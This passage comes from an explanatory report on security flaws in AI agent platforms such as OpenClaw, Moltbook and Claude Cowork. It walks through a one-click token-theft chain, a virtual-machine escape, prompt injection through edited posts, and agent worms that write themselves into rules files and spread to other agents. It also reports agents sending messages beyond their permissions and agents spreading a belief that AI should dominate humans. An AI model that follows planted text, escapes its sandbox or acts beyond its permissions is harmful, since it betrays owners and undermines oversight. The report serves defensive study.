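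| Sign-ups for a planned developer product | 29,631 email addresses | Send spam or phishing emails |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, including any keys inside |
| Public posts | All of them | Rewrite them |

Wiz gives a total of 35,000 email addresses. Reuters, republished in Carrier Management (2026), reported the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners" and over a million credentials. The email counts may be compatible if only about 6,000 of the 17,000 owners had an address on file, since adding the 29,631 sign-ups gives a little over 35,000. Wiz's query skipped owners without an address, which suggests that there were some, but neither source explains the difference.

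The number of tokens is also a poor measure of the number of working agents. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had his own agent register a million accounts, which the site did nothing to prevent. If those accounts were already there when Wiz counted, two-thirds of the exposed tokens belonged to him.

Moltbook fixed the flaws within three hours, but it took several attempts. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the agent and owner tables about an hour and a half later, then private messages. Wiz then discovered that outsiders could still edit posts. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, including the one that held sign-ups. Moltbook finished the last repair at 01:00 the next day, and Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had run the "What Would Elon Do?" experiment, found the same flaw independently,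 so other people could have found it too.

### Why a key in a message can be worse than the token

A Moltbook token worked only on Moltbook. A thief could use it to impersonate an agent, damage its reputation or deceive others who trusted it. This could matter a great deal for a popular account. But Moltbook issued the tokens, so it could cancel them all.

Some of the private messages contained keys for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. A thief could use an OpenAI key without returning to Moltbook, running models at the owner's expense and possibly reaching other data that the key gave access to. Moltbook's repairs did not disable these keys, so owners had to cancel them at OpenAI. An owner might not have known to do this if an agent had sent the key in a message on its own.

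Wiz doesn't say how many of the 4,060 conversations contained keys, but even a few keys could have caused more financial damage than many tokens for accounts that Nagli's agent created.

The flaw also let outsiders edit existing posts, which created a different kind of danger. Agents read Moltbook posts as input, so an attacker could place instructions where thousands of agents would find them. Anyone, human or bot, could already plant text by posting on the site, but the flaw let an attacker rewrite a popular post by a trusted agent instead of waiting for a new post to attract readers. Nagli showed that this worked by replacing the title and text of one post with a harmless notice.

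An attacker with a stolen token could also send an agent private messages in the name of another agent it already knew. A rule to trust only familiar senders would not have caught these messages.

### References instead of keys

OpenClaw has moved towards keeping keys out of the agent's files. Version 2026.2.26, from 26 February, added tools that find plaintext keys and replace them with references, according to clawdbot.pages.dev's *External Secrets Management + ACP Thread Agents + Routing CLI* (2026), an unofficial copy of the changelog.

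A secret reference records where the gateway can find a key, such as in an environment variable, a separate file or a password manager like 1Password. The gateway looks up the key when it starts and keeps it in memory. For requests to a model provider, most of the software then handles a stand-in, an encrypted string that is useless outside the gateway. The gateway swaps in the real key as late as the provider's software allows, so a log or error message that records the request is less likely to contain it.

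References are optional, and each one protects only the key it replaces. According to OpenClaw, backups, copied settings and old generated files can still contain the original key. If an owner converts the main settings file but keeps an old backup, an agent that can search the disk may still find the keys there. By OpenClaw's criteria, the move to references is complete only when the owner has replaced every supported key, cleaned up the leftover copies, run a check that finds no more of them, and isolated the keys that cannot use references.

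### The local secret store

OpenClaw 2.0 came with a store for keys on the owner's machine. According to the release notes, *v2026.8.1*, protected credentials can reach supported services without appearing in any text the model receives.

OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes two kinds of entry, protected secrets and agent-readable entries. Nobody can read a protected secret back through the control interface once it is saved, and the gateway uses it only where a setting refers to it or an optional proxy is on. An agent-readable entry is an ordinary environment variable. The gateway passes it in plain text to commands the agent runs on the gateway's machine, so the agent can print, send or save it. An owner who stores an important key as an agent-readable entry loses most of the store's benefit.

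The agent can also ask for a key it needs. The owner types the key into a masked field, and the gateway writes it straight to the store, so it never enters the chat. This method would prevent the kind of leak Snyk found in moltyverse-email if the skill's author used it.

OpenClaw's shared secret store does not encrypt the values it saves on disk, as OpenClaw acknowledges. It keeps them in an SQLite file that only the user account running the gateway may open, and OpenClaw recommends an external vault to owners who need more protection. In late October 2026, an updated version of OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* described many changes to the proxy but no switch to encrypted storage.

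File permissions keep out other people's accounts but do little against malware running under the owner's account, such as the program in Hudson Rock's case, or against an unsandboxed agent that runs commands under that account. OpenClaw says that a secret reference does not stop such an agent from reading files, and that the sandbox is meant to restrict file access.

Encryption would help if someone stole a backup or copied the database, as long as the decryption key was stored elsewhere. Encrypting the whole disk protects a laptop that is switched off, but not once the owner has logged in and malware can open files normally. Even an encrypted password store offers limited protection on an infected machine, because Atomic Stealer, the malware in the ClawHavoc campaign, also collects passwords from the Mac's keychain.

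### Using a key without seeing it

The gateway has to decrypt a key to use it, and the agent's job is to request that use. An agent with access to a mailbox can forward the owner's mail without knowing the password. Even perfect encryption of the password would not have stopped Walsh's attack, which worked through a script that already had access to the inbox.

OpenClaw's optional proxy gives the agent's commands a stand-in for each key or other secret. The owner lists the exact web addresses where each secret may be used, and the proxy inserts the real one only into requests to those addresses. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the stand-in to an attacker's server, the attacker can't use it.

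But if the agent sends a harmful request to a permitted address, the proxy adds the key and lets it through. For example, the proxy can't tell whether the owner wanted a refund that the agent requests from the payment service. A permitted service might also repeat the key in its reply, which would expose the key to the agent.

The proxy was still off by default in October. It works only for commands that run on the gateway's machine outside a sandbox, where the unencrypted database is also stored. The proxy does not stop these commands from opening the database directly, so an owner would have to block access to the file some other way.

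Hermes Agent has an optional proxy, described in Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, that gives programs inside the sandbox stand-ins for the real keys. The main process runs outside the sandbox and still uses the real keys, which may be in an environment file. The proxy protects the keys from a hostile program in the sandbox, but not from one that reaches the main machine.

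Auth0, a company that sells login and access systems, argues that the main problem is that all skills have the same access, rather than how keys are stored. Even if the owner encrypts the file that holds the keys and changes them regularly, a compromisedskill can still use that access. A calendar skill, for example, can reach a GitHub token it doesn't need.

Auth0 has a commercial interest in this argument, and its description of OpenClaw keeping tokens in a single plain file predates the protected store. The criticism still applies in part, because the store serves the whole gateway and the proxy limits where each secret can be sent but not which skill can use it. If one skill is allowed to use the GitHub token at GitHub, another skill on the same agent probably can too.

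Changing the keys helps only against someone who has copied them. If an attacker controls the agent through its memory, the owner will give the new keys to the same agent, and the attacker can keep using them. A key with fewer permissions, such as one that can read a calendar but not delete from it, would limit the harm.

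## Which ordinary software flaws let attackers in?

An attacker who steals a gateway token still needs a connection to the gateway. Ordinary programming errors have given outsiders both, and an attacker who has both doesn't need prompt injection. An owner could therefore lose control of the machine even with the model that scores best on prompt injection tests.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 OpenClaw security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the software at fault. An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it.

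| Part of the software | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules about which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| The step from a model's request to a tool | 69 | 14.7% |
| The sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Only 11 advisories concern the context, where prompt injection happens. This low count doesn't make injection a minor danger, because advisories are suited to defects that a programmer can find in the code and fix in the next version. A model's tendency to accept what it reads can't be fixed that way. Most of the fixable flaws in the table are in places where any networked program might have them.

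### How a web page reaches a local port

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to the project's documentation, but owners can remove this protection. The quickest way to reach an agent on a rented server from home is to let the gateway accept connections from anywhere. OpenClaw recommends an encrypted tunnel instead. Techzine contradicts the documentation, reporting that OpenClaw listens on every network interface by default. The default differs for container installations, which may explain the disagreement.

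The owner's web browser is a less obvious way in. It runs on the same machine as the gateway, so its connections count as local, and it runs scripts from every website the owner visits. Browsers limit the danger with the same-origin policy, which restricts how a script from one site can interact with other sites or with programs on the owner's machine.

The rule does not cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The browser only reports which site the script came from, and the receiving program has to accept or reject the connection. OpenClaw's gateway uses WebSockets, and in January 2026 it accepted connections from any site, according to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026).

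### Gateways open to the internet

On 25 January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet, according to MITRE. The control interface is the web page where an owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. The researcher took credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, then used the chat window to make the agent run its skills. This led to root access (unrestricted administrator powers) inside the agent's container.

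The credentials worked outside the container, even though root access inside a container does not automatically extend to the rest of the machine. The researcher did not need a subtle bug, because the agent treated anyone at the control interface as its owner. MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may come from abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy as well as from low-level bugs.

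The best-documented scan is *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that maps the internet, which published the exact search it used. On 31 January, the scan found 21,639 exposed instances, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search matched web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so the figure counts control pages reachable from the public internet, not agents that a stranger could take over. Most of the pages required a token before they showed or did anything.

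At least 30% of the instances appeared to run on rented servers in Alibaba's cloud rather than on laptops at home, although Censys warns that its view of the internet may exaggerate that share. The search would also have missed agents behind a private tunnel, and nobody has a reliable count of those.

Other scans produced very different totals. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 instances seen between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214 from a February scan by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's figure later reached 135,000 and that Censys data showed 63,070 live instances on 31 March.

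The largest number, almost 500,000, comes from a live Censys search that Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks ran during an interview in late March, according to Claw Times. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats the figure. It is about eight times the 63,070 that CyberDesserts found in Censys data at around the same time. CyberDesserts published its query, which required Censys to have identified the software on one of four ports in a very recent scan. Maor's figure came without a query, so the smaller number is safer to use.

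The scan counts don't establish whether the number of open gateways rose or fell. CyberDesserts interprets the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 as a sign that owners had closed their gateways. Some surely had, but the two figures come from different companies' scanners. Censys's own counts tripled between January and March, but it used different queries for them.

A count of exposed instances also doesn't measure how many an attacker could break into. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of its 40,214 instances, just under a third, as open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on the machine from afar. The figures in *ASTELD* imply a share of about 3%. Scanners usually infer such weaknesses from the software version, since breaking in to check would be a crime, but an attack on an outdated version may still require a token or a click from the owner. SecurityScorecard also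 linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

Attackers were looking for AI agents. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy systems to record attacks, logged 52 queries between 10 March and 13 April that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI tools. CyberDesserts reported that 9,993 internet addresses were probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March, and the monitoring service GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use that port too, so not every probe was a search for agents.

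### One visit to a hostile page

Keeping the gateway off the internet gave no protection against CVE-2026-25253, the best-known flaw in OpenClaw. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.) The victim only had to visit a hostile web page in a browser that had previously logged in to the control interface. depthfirst describes an attack in five steps:

1. The hostile page opened the victim's control interface through a link that named the attacker's server as the gateway.
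2. The interface accepted the new address, connected at once and sent the stored gateway token to the attacker.
3. A script on the hostile page opened a second connection, from the victim's browser to the real gateway on the local port, and logged in with the token.
4. The token carried administrator rights, so the script could turn off the approval prompts and move command execution out of the sandbox.
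5. The script could then run any command on the victim's machine.

The whole sequence took milliseconds, and the victim didn't type or approve anything. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the sandbox for the fourth step, because the token that controlled everything else also controlled the sandbox's settings. The sandbox could therefore restrain a misbehaving agent, but not someone who had stolen the token.

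The project's advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, or high, because the attack works over the network, is simple to carry out and requires no account, although the victim must open a page. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. The fixed version came out on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), two days before depthfirst published the details.

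CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover* credits Mav Levin, a researcher at depthfirst, with finding the bug. The company's automated code analysis had flagged the token leak, and Levin combined it with the gateway's failure to check where connections came from. Someone else had reported the same bug independently, possibly the security company Ethiack, since NVD links to an article by it.

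After the repair, the control interface asked the owner to confirm any new gateway address. This stopped the token from leaking this way but did not address the assumption that a local connection must come from the owner. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes another attack that exploited this assumption without a leaked token. A script on a website connected to the local gateway and could guess its password hundreds of times per second because the limit on login attempts did not apply to local connections. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the script as a trusted device without asking anyone.

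A script making 200 guesses per second would try 10,000 common passwords in under a minute. It would not have guessed a long random password before the browser tab was closed, so the risk depended heavily on the owner's password.

### Usernames, folder names and permitted commands

Version 2026.1.29 also fixed two other flaws with CVE numbers, which Techzine summarises. CVE-2026-24763 (score 8.8) let attackers escape the Docker sandbox by changing the PATH, the list of folders where a system looks for programs. CVE-2026-25157 (score 7.8) affected the Mac app's connections to remote machines, where a maliciously named project folder could make the app run commands. GitLab's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has OS Command Injection via Project Root Path in sshNodeCommand* traces this second flaw to two related errors in the same component. Like the contact card that Imperva used, the folder name was data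 that the software mixed into instructions it would later carry out.

Many flaws in the messaging channels were mistakes about identity. In one case that GitLab lists, OpenClaw could recognise approved Telegram users by username instead of by their permanent account number. Telegram users can give up a username, and a stranger who then claimed it would be able to command the agent. In another, a Slack setting that let anyone message the agent also let them run privileged commands. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the first kind of mistake recurred because each of 15 channel adapters had its own code for checking senders.

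OpenClaw decided which commands could run by comparing their text with a list of permitted ones, but the same command can be written in many ways. It can continue on the next line, use an abbreviated option or run through a utility that contains dozens of others. Each trick led to a separate advisory and fix, although they all worked because the text of a command does not reliably show what it will do.

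Suwansathit and colleagues also showed that three flaws in the gateway and the component that runs commands, none rated above high, could combine into a complete route from a model's tool request to running commands on the owner's machine. They attribute this to how OpenClaw enforces trust: each layer applies its own rules for whom to trust, so fixing one layer does not correct the assumptions in the next. A maintainer who ranks reports one at a time can easily leave such a combination unfixed.

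Access problems were also the largest group in *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of reports about OpenClaw. They made up 35.3% of the classified weaknesses, followed by exposure at 18.4% and injection of all kinds at 16.7%. However, the access group includes agents that exceeded their permissions with no attacker present. For example, one user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

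### What 1,309 reports measure

OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14 (about 13%) and rejected the other 95. They published 43% of the reports not marked critical.

One reason is that finding a flaw in a famous program brings rewards. Steinberger writes in the same post that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy", and the security company AISLE advertises itself as the number one source of OpenClaw disclosures. A critical finding attracts more attention than a moderate one, which tempts people to exaggerate how serious a flaw is.

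AI has also made bug reports easy to write. Steinberger points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its rewards for bug reports in January after a flood of submissions that sounded technical but described nothing exploitable. The same tools also find real flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint programme with OpenAI that sends engineers with AI models to help open-source projects. The programme found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in its first week, and Trail of Bits warns that overworked maintainers have to separate such findings from plausible false alarms.

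The number of advisories depends heavily on how much attention OpenClaw gets, as their dates show. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 73 in the 17 days to 16 February, 150 in the next 12 days, and 247 in the following six and a half weeks. The daily rate nearly tripled in late February, from about four to more than twelve, and then fell to about five. It rose because more people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw's code changed fast, but it can hardly have become three times worse in two weeks and then recovered. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published advisories by 15 May, which puts the rate in early May at between four and five a day.

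A rival agent with ten advisories may be safer than OpenClaw, or fewer people may have examined it. Published advisories at least show that someone found the flaws and that owners can learn which version to install.

The 746 rejected reports are also hard to interpret, because the maintainers who wrote the code decide what counts as a flaw. Some of Steinberger's examples are plainly not flaws, such as the complaint that someone who already has the token can do harm with it. But a report can be invalid under the project's trust model and still describe something an owner should worry about. For example, another rejected complaint was that plugins execute code. Plugins are supposed to do that, but the skills in the ClawHavoc campaign harmed people by getting code to run on their machines.

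The 535 published advisories can also overstate the risk to most owners. OpenClaw says that most of its hardening work concerns installations with several users, which most owners don't have. Steinberger has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Slack and Telegram flaws fit that description, since they affect only owners who use those channels with the affected settings.

### The Trail of Bits audit

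A planned audit gives better evidence than volunteered reports because one team does the searching and people confirm each finding before it is counted. Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, using OpenAI's Codex to search for flaws and its own experts to check the results. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed all the flaws that required action in version 2026.8.1, the 2.0 release, and in the long-term support version 2026.7.33.

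One of several recurring flaws was that permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next. Suppose a colleague is allowed to ask the agent about the owner's calendar but not to send mail. If the question starts a second task that runs with the owner's full rights, the restriction on sending mail no longer applies.

In other cases, the software had several internal names for the same thing, so a block on one name did not stop a request that used another. The auditors also found cases where OpenClaw checked one thing and later used another, as when a program approves one file and then opens a different one.

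A task could also keep running after the owner revoked its permission, if the program checked permission only when the task started. In a chatbot session, this error might last a few minutes. A persistent agent's processes can run for days, so the auditors recommended checking permissions again while a task is running.

These causes closely resemble the scattered trust decisions that Suwansathit and colleagues described in April. Hundreds of repairs between April and the audit had evidently not changed that part of the design, although it is encouraging that the audit found no critical flaws. The audit was not fully independent, since OpenAI supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. Still, it confirmed 24 flaws, so it does not appear to have been lenient, and its results are more informative than any number of unverified reports.

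### A way out of Claude Cowork's sandbox

Claude Cowork had a stronger boundary than an ordinary OpenClaw installation. On a Mac, its local sessions ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own Linux system, and the owner chose which folders to share with it. Anthropic explained in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that it wanted to limit the damage an agent could do, partly by controlling the agent's environment.

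On 23 July, the company Accomplish AI disclosed a way for Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to escape the virtual machine it runs in on a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's entire file system, which only the virtual machine's root user was supposed to reach. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system, let an ordinary user become root. The agent could then read and change anything the logged-in Mac user could, including login keys and cloud credentials.

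The researcher Oren Yomtov said that his team connected one folder and sent one short message, and the agent escaped the folder without a permission prompt. The demonstration shows how a software flaw can make a successful injection more harmful. Even after an injection, Claude would normally have been confined to the shared folder, but the kernel flaw removed that limit. The team was acting as the user, so the demonstration does not show how often a stranger's email could make Claude do the same.

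Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users who ran local sessions were exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix, according to The Next Web. But the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for anyone who keeps that setting.

Researchers at the security company Armadin had described a separate chain of weaknesses in Cowork for Windows three weeks earlier. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that an attacker could gain root access inside the virtual machine and remove the limits on which internet addresses the machine could contact. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer.

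OpenClaw's maintainers reject some reports on similar grounds, and the argument is partly reasonable. Someone who can run programs on a laptop can usually read its files without Cowork's help. But such an attacker could also work inside the virtual machine, where the laptop's security software may not be able to monitor them. SC Media raises this concern about tools of this kind on non-technical users' machines.

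According to The Next Web, Mac users who choose to keep running Cowork locally remain exposed unless they restrict the file sharing and tighten the Linux settings themselves. Few people who installed an agent for office work are likely to know how to do this.

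## Can one compromised agent infect others?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to deliver the hostile text or code to every victim, though a single email or skill may reach thousands of them. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next, so the attacker only has to reach the first machine. Traditional worms broke in through particular software flaws, and a patch could stop them. An agent worm can be ordinary text that spreads when one agent sends it and another follows the instructions in it.

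### Three conditions

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as infected if the agent has the worm's text in a file it loads in later sessions, carries out the attacker's task after a restart, and sends the text to others during normal use.

Memory poisoning can already achieve the first two. An earlier worm, Morris II, showed the third in a simplified test system, where self-copying prompts spread between email assistants. AgentWorm combines all three on unmodified OpenClaw. It gets the agent to add the hostile text to two places in its rules file. One copy makes the agent carry out the attacker's task at the start of each session, and the other makes it attach the worm to ordinary replies in group chats.

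### 2,250 trials on a closed network

The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw 2026.3.12 on one isolated machine. The agents had separate settings and files, and could reach each other only through a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected one agent by hand, and it then tried to infect a newcomer by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill or sending the text directly. The worm carried one of three tasks: collecting information about the machine, wasting its computing power, or fetching further orders from a server. The researchers tested five models and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, method and task, for a total of 2,250 trials.

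The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the worm's text was in the rules file, the task ran when they restarted the agent, and the agent then included the worm in its reply to a harmless message in a new channel.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
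| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted nearly every skill, probably because skills normally come with setup instructions. However, the paper lists pre-installed skill packages among the parts the researchers scripted, so the 82% may leave out the agent's chance to refuse to install the skill.

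The infected agent also had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation, and could send follow-up messages when the newcomer hesitated. The average success rate on the first attempt alone was about 46%. In a real group chat, people might notice one agent repeatedly urging another to change its rules.

The figures from Zhang, Wei and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the worm's success does not depend on the task it carries. When GLM-5 received the worm by direct message, 62% of trials succeeded if the task was to collect information, but only 16% if it was to fetch orders from a server.

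An agent can also spread the worm without carrying out the worm's task. Kimi-K2.5 let the worm's text into its rules file in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the task in only 48%, often because it refused the command after the restart. The owner of such an agent would see no damage on their own machine while it infected others.

### Restarts, longer chains and other agents

Once the text was in the rules file, no agent removed it. In all 90 further trials, it was still there after five restarts. The agent carried out the task again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

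The researchers also tested how far the worm could spread along chains of up to five hops, running 30 chains per route. It travelled 4.8 hops on average through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Agents pass on only the name of a skill or the address of a web page, so its content stays the same. Direct messages carried the worm less far because each model has to write the text out again, and small changes accumulate. For example, an order from a "coordinator" could become a suggestion from a peer, which the next agent was less likely to follow. These restart and chain tests apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the easiest to infect, so the worm would probably make fewer hops with other models.

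The original worm failed on Hermes Agent, which scans skills for suspicious commands and blocked every original version. Hermes also reads a skill's full instructions only when a task calls for them. The researchers rewrote the worm to get past the scanner and wait for a suitable task. It then succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. The web-page route failed because Hermes blocks addresses on a private network, where the testbed's pages were hosted. This failure is therefore little evidence of how Hermes would handle a hostile page on the public internet.

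Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, also got a worm to spread between different agent programs. They tested three open-source programs, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. One message from an ordinary account could start a three-hop chain in each program, and another chain crossed from one program to the next. The worm spread through scheduled runs like OpenClaw's heartbeat without anyone sending another message, so its speed depended largely on the time between runs. Zha and Wang report 100% success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old, small models by 2026, but don't say how many trials they ran.

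### Written rules, blocked commands and a sandbox

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested defences on four of their five models, leaving out Nemotron. Without added protection, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful, which many owners already give their agents, lowered the success rate to 55%. An explicit rule to treat outside content as data made little further difference (53%). A rule against changing the workspace files at a stranger's request lowered the rate to 37%. When this rule failed, the model had usually found the owner's rule and the worm's text in the same file, given them equal weight, and followed the worm's instructions, which were more specific.

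OpenClaw's built-in controls don't depend on the model's judgement. The researchers tested limits on shell commands and a sandbox that discards file changes at the end of each session.

| Protection | Text persisted | Task ran | Worm passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting shell commands stopped the attacker's task but hardly slowed the worm, because OpenClaw can edit files and send messages without the shell. The 0% in the last column could easily mislead an owner, since 70% of these agents still passed the worm on.

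The sandbox stopped the infection because changes to the rules file never reached the real copy. But the researchers checked for spread in a new channel, after the worm's text would have been gone. An agent might still repeat the text during the session when it first reads it. When Zha and Wang turned off file writing in one of their programs, the worm no longer persisted but could still spread. Such a worm would have to reach another agent before each session ended.

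Zhang, Wei and colleagues searched GitHub for public OpenClaw settings files on 27 April 2026 to find out how many owners use these controls. They found 82 usable files, and none had the sandbox turned on. Three files restricted commands, but none of those three was among the 36 personal backups or 14 active deployments. Gateway authentication was turned on in 51 files. It keeps strangers out of the control interface but doesn't stop the worm, which arrives through a channel the agent already reads.

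The sample of 36 backups is small, and people who publish their settings may differ from other owners. Even if the sample were random, finding no sandbox in it would be consistent with nearly 10% of owners using one. The researchers also checked 393 public templates that define an agent's persona, and about 45% contained some security advice, often about privacy. The paper says in one place that none of the templates protected the agent's configuration files and in another that fewer than five did.

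Inconvenience may explain part of this. One owner reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and then lowered the setting.

### From one agent to 40,000

Zhang, Wei and colleagues use their success rates to estimate how fast the worm could spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, a number based on the project's own count of active installations. They assume each infected agent contacts five others per round. With MiniMax-M2.5, each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per round. With Kimi-K2.5, it would infect 5 × 0.40 = 2.

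Infected agents stay infected, so with MiniMax-M2.5 the total at first grows by a factor of 1 + 4.2 = 5.2 per cycle. Over five cycles, one infected agent becomes about 5, then 27, 141, 731 and 3,802. Growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain, and the total levels off after seven or eight cycles. The paper also mentions near-total infection after about five cycles, but its formula gives less than a tenth of the 40,000 agents by then.

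The model also includes cleanup. In each cycle, a share *c* of infected agents recovers, for example because their owners reset them, but they can be infected again. If *k* is the number of contacts and *s* the success rate, new infections and recoveries eventually balance when this share of all agents is infected:

1 − *g*/*b*, where *b* = ln(1 + *ks*) and *g* = −ln(1 − *c*)

The logarithms convert growth and recovery per cycle into continuous rates. With MiniMax-M2.5 and 5% of infected agents cleaned up per cycle, *b* is 1.65 and *g* is 0.051, so about 97% of agents would be infected. With Kimi-K2.5, the share would be 95%. If owners cleaned up half of infected agents per cycle, the shares would still be 58% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 37% for Kimi-K2.5.

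Cleanup has so little effect in the model because every repaired agent is as vulnerable as before. In practice, an owner who found a worm in the rules file would probably also change the settings, and an OpenClaw update could protect many agents at once, but the model includes neither possibility.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model's agents also never run out of new contacts. With 5% cleanup, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average, which gives it about 100 chances to infect others. A real agent in a family group chat would keep meeting the same few agents. If each agent knew only two others and caught the worm from one of them, it could infect at most one more. With an 84% chance of infection at each step, the worm would reach about six agents on average before it stopped spreading. An agent that talks only to its owner could not pass the worm on.

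A worm can also spread more easily when some agents have many more contacts than others. An agent that posts in hundreds of groups could infect far more than five others, even if most agents are hard to reach. An average of five contacts therefore doesn't show whether an outbreak would grow, because that depends on which agents are connected to each other.

The model also treats all agents as equally vulnerable. In a mixed population, an agent might contact five others, only one of which runs a susceptible language model with the default settings. At MiniMax-M2.5's success rate, that would mean 0.84 new infections per cycle instead of 4.2. In one respect, though, the model underestimates the spread, because it counts only agents that carry out the attacker's task. Kimi-K2.5 passed the worm on in 55% of trials, which would give 2.75 new infections per cycle instead of 2.

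The success rates depend on agents accepting setup advice from other agents. In the paper's example, the victim has just joined a group and is receiving instructions for getting started, so a change to its rules seems normal. An established agent has less reason to accept such a request. However, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites research in which all 18 models tested could be made to carry out harmful requests from another agent that they would have refused from a person.

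The AgentWorm trials tested five models, none of them from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Four were among the most popular choices for OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, so the selection reflects real use. However, the trials do not show how the strongest proprietary models would perform.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea and the drive to spread it. When the idea was that AI should dominate humans, it spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread much more widely. For example, agents running Haiku took up a campaign for whales and began planning a project to protect them.

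A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, whereas AgentWorm still succeeded in 37% of trials against the most effective written rule. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and attacks were different. The warning probably also worked better because it described the exact threat.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call such ideas a real but currently limited risk. Their study, which came partly from Claude's maker, Anthropic, also covered ideas that make an agent take a particular action. Both kinds spread by getting agents to write them into their memory and configuration files. However, the coding experiment tested only beliefs, and it judged whether an agent was infected by what it wrote in its memory file. MemGhost's harmless-looking emails fooled GPT-5.4 far more often than cruder attacks did, so a worm that looked equally harmless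 might get past models that reject an openly hostile one.

### What agents encountered on Moltbook

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two requirements for harmful behaviour to spread between agents: a path that carries text from one agent to another, and a recipient that acts on that text. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents whose database was briefly open to anyone, provided such a path on a large scale.

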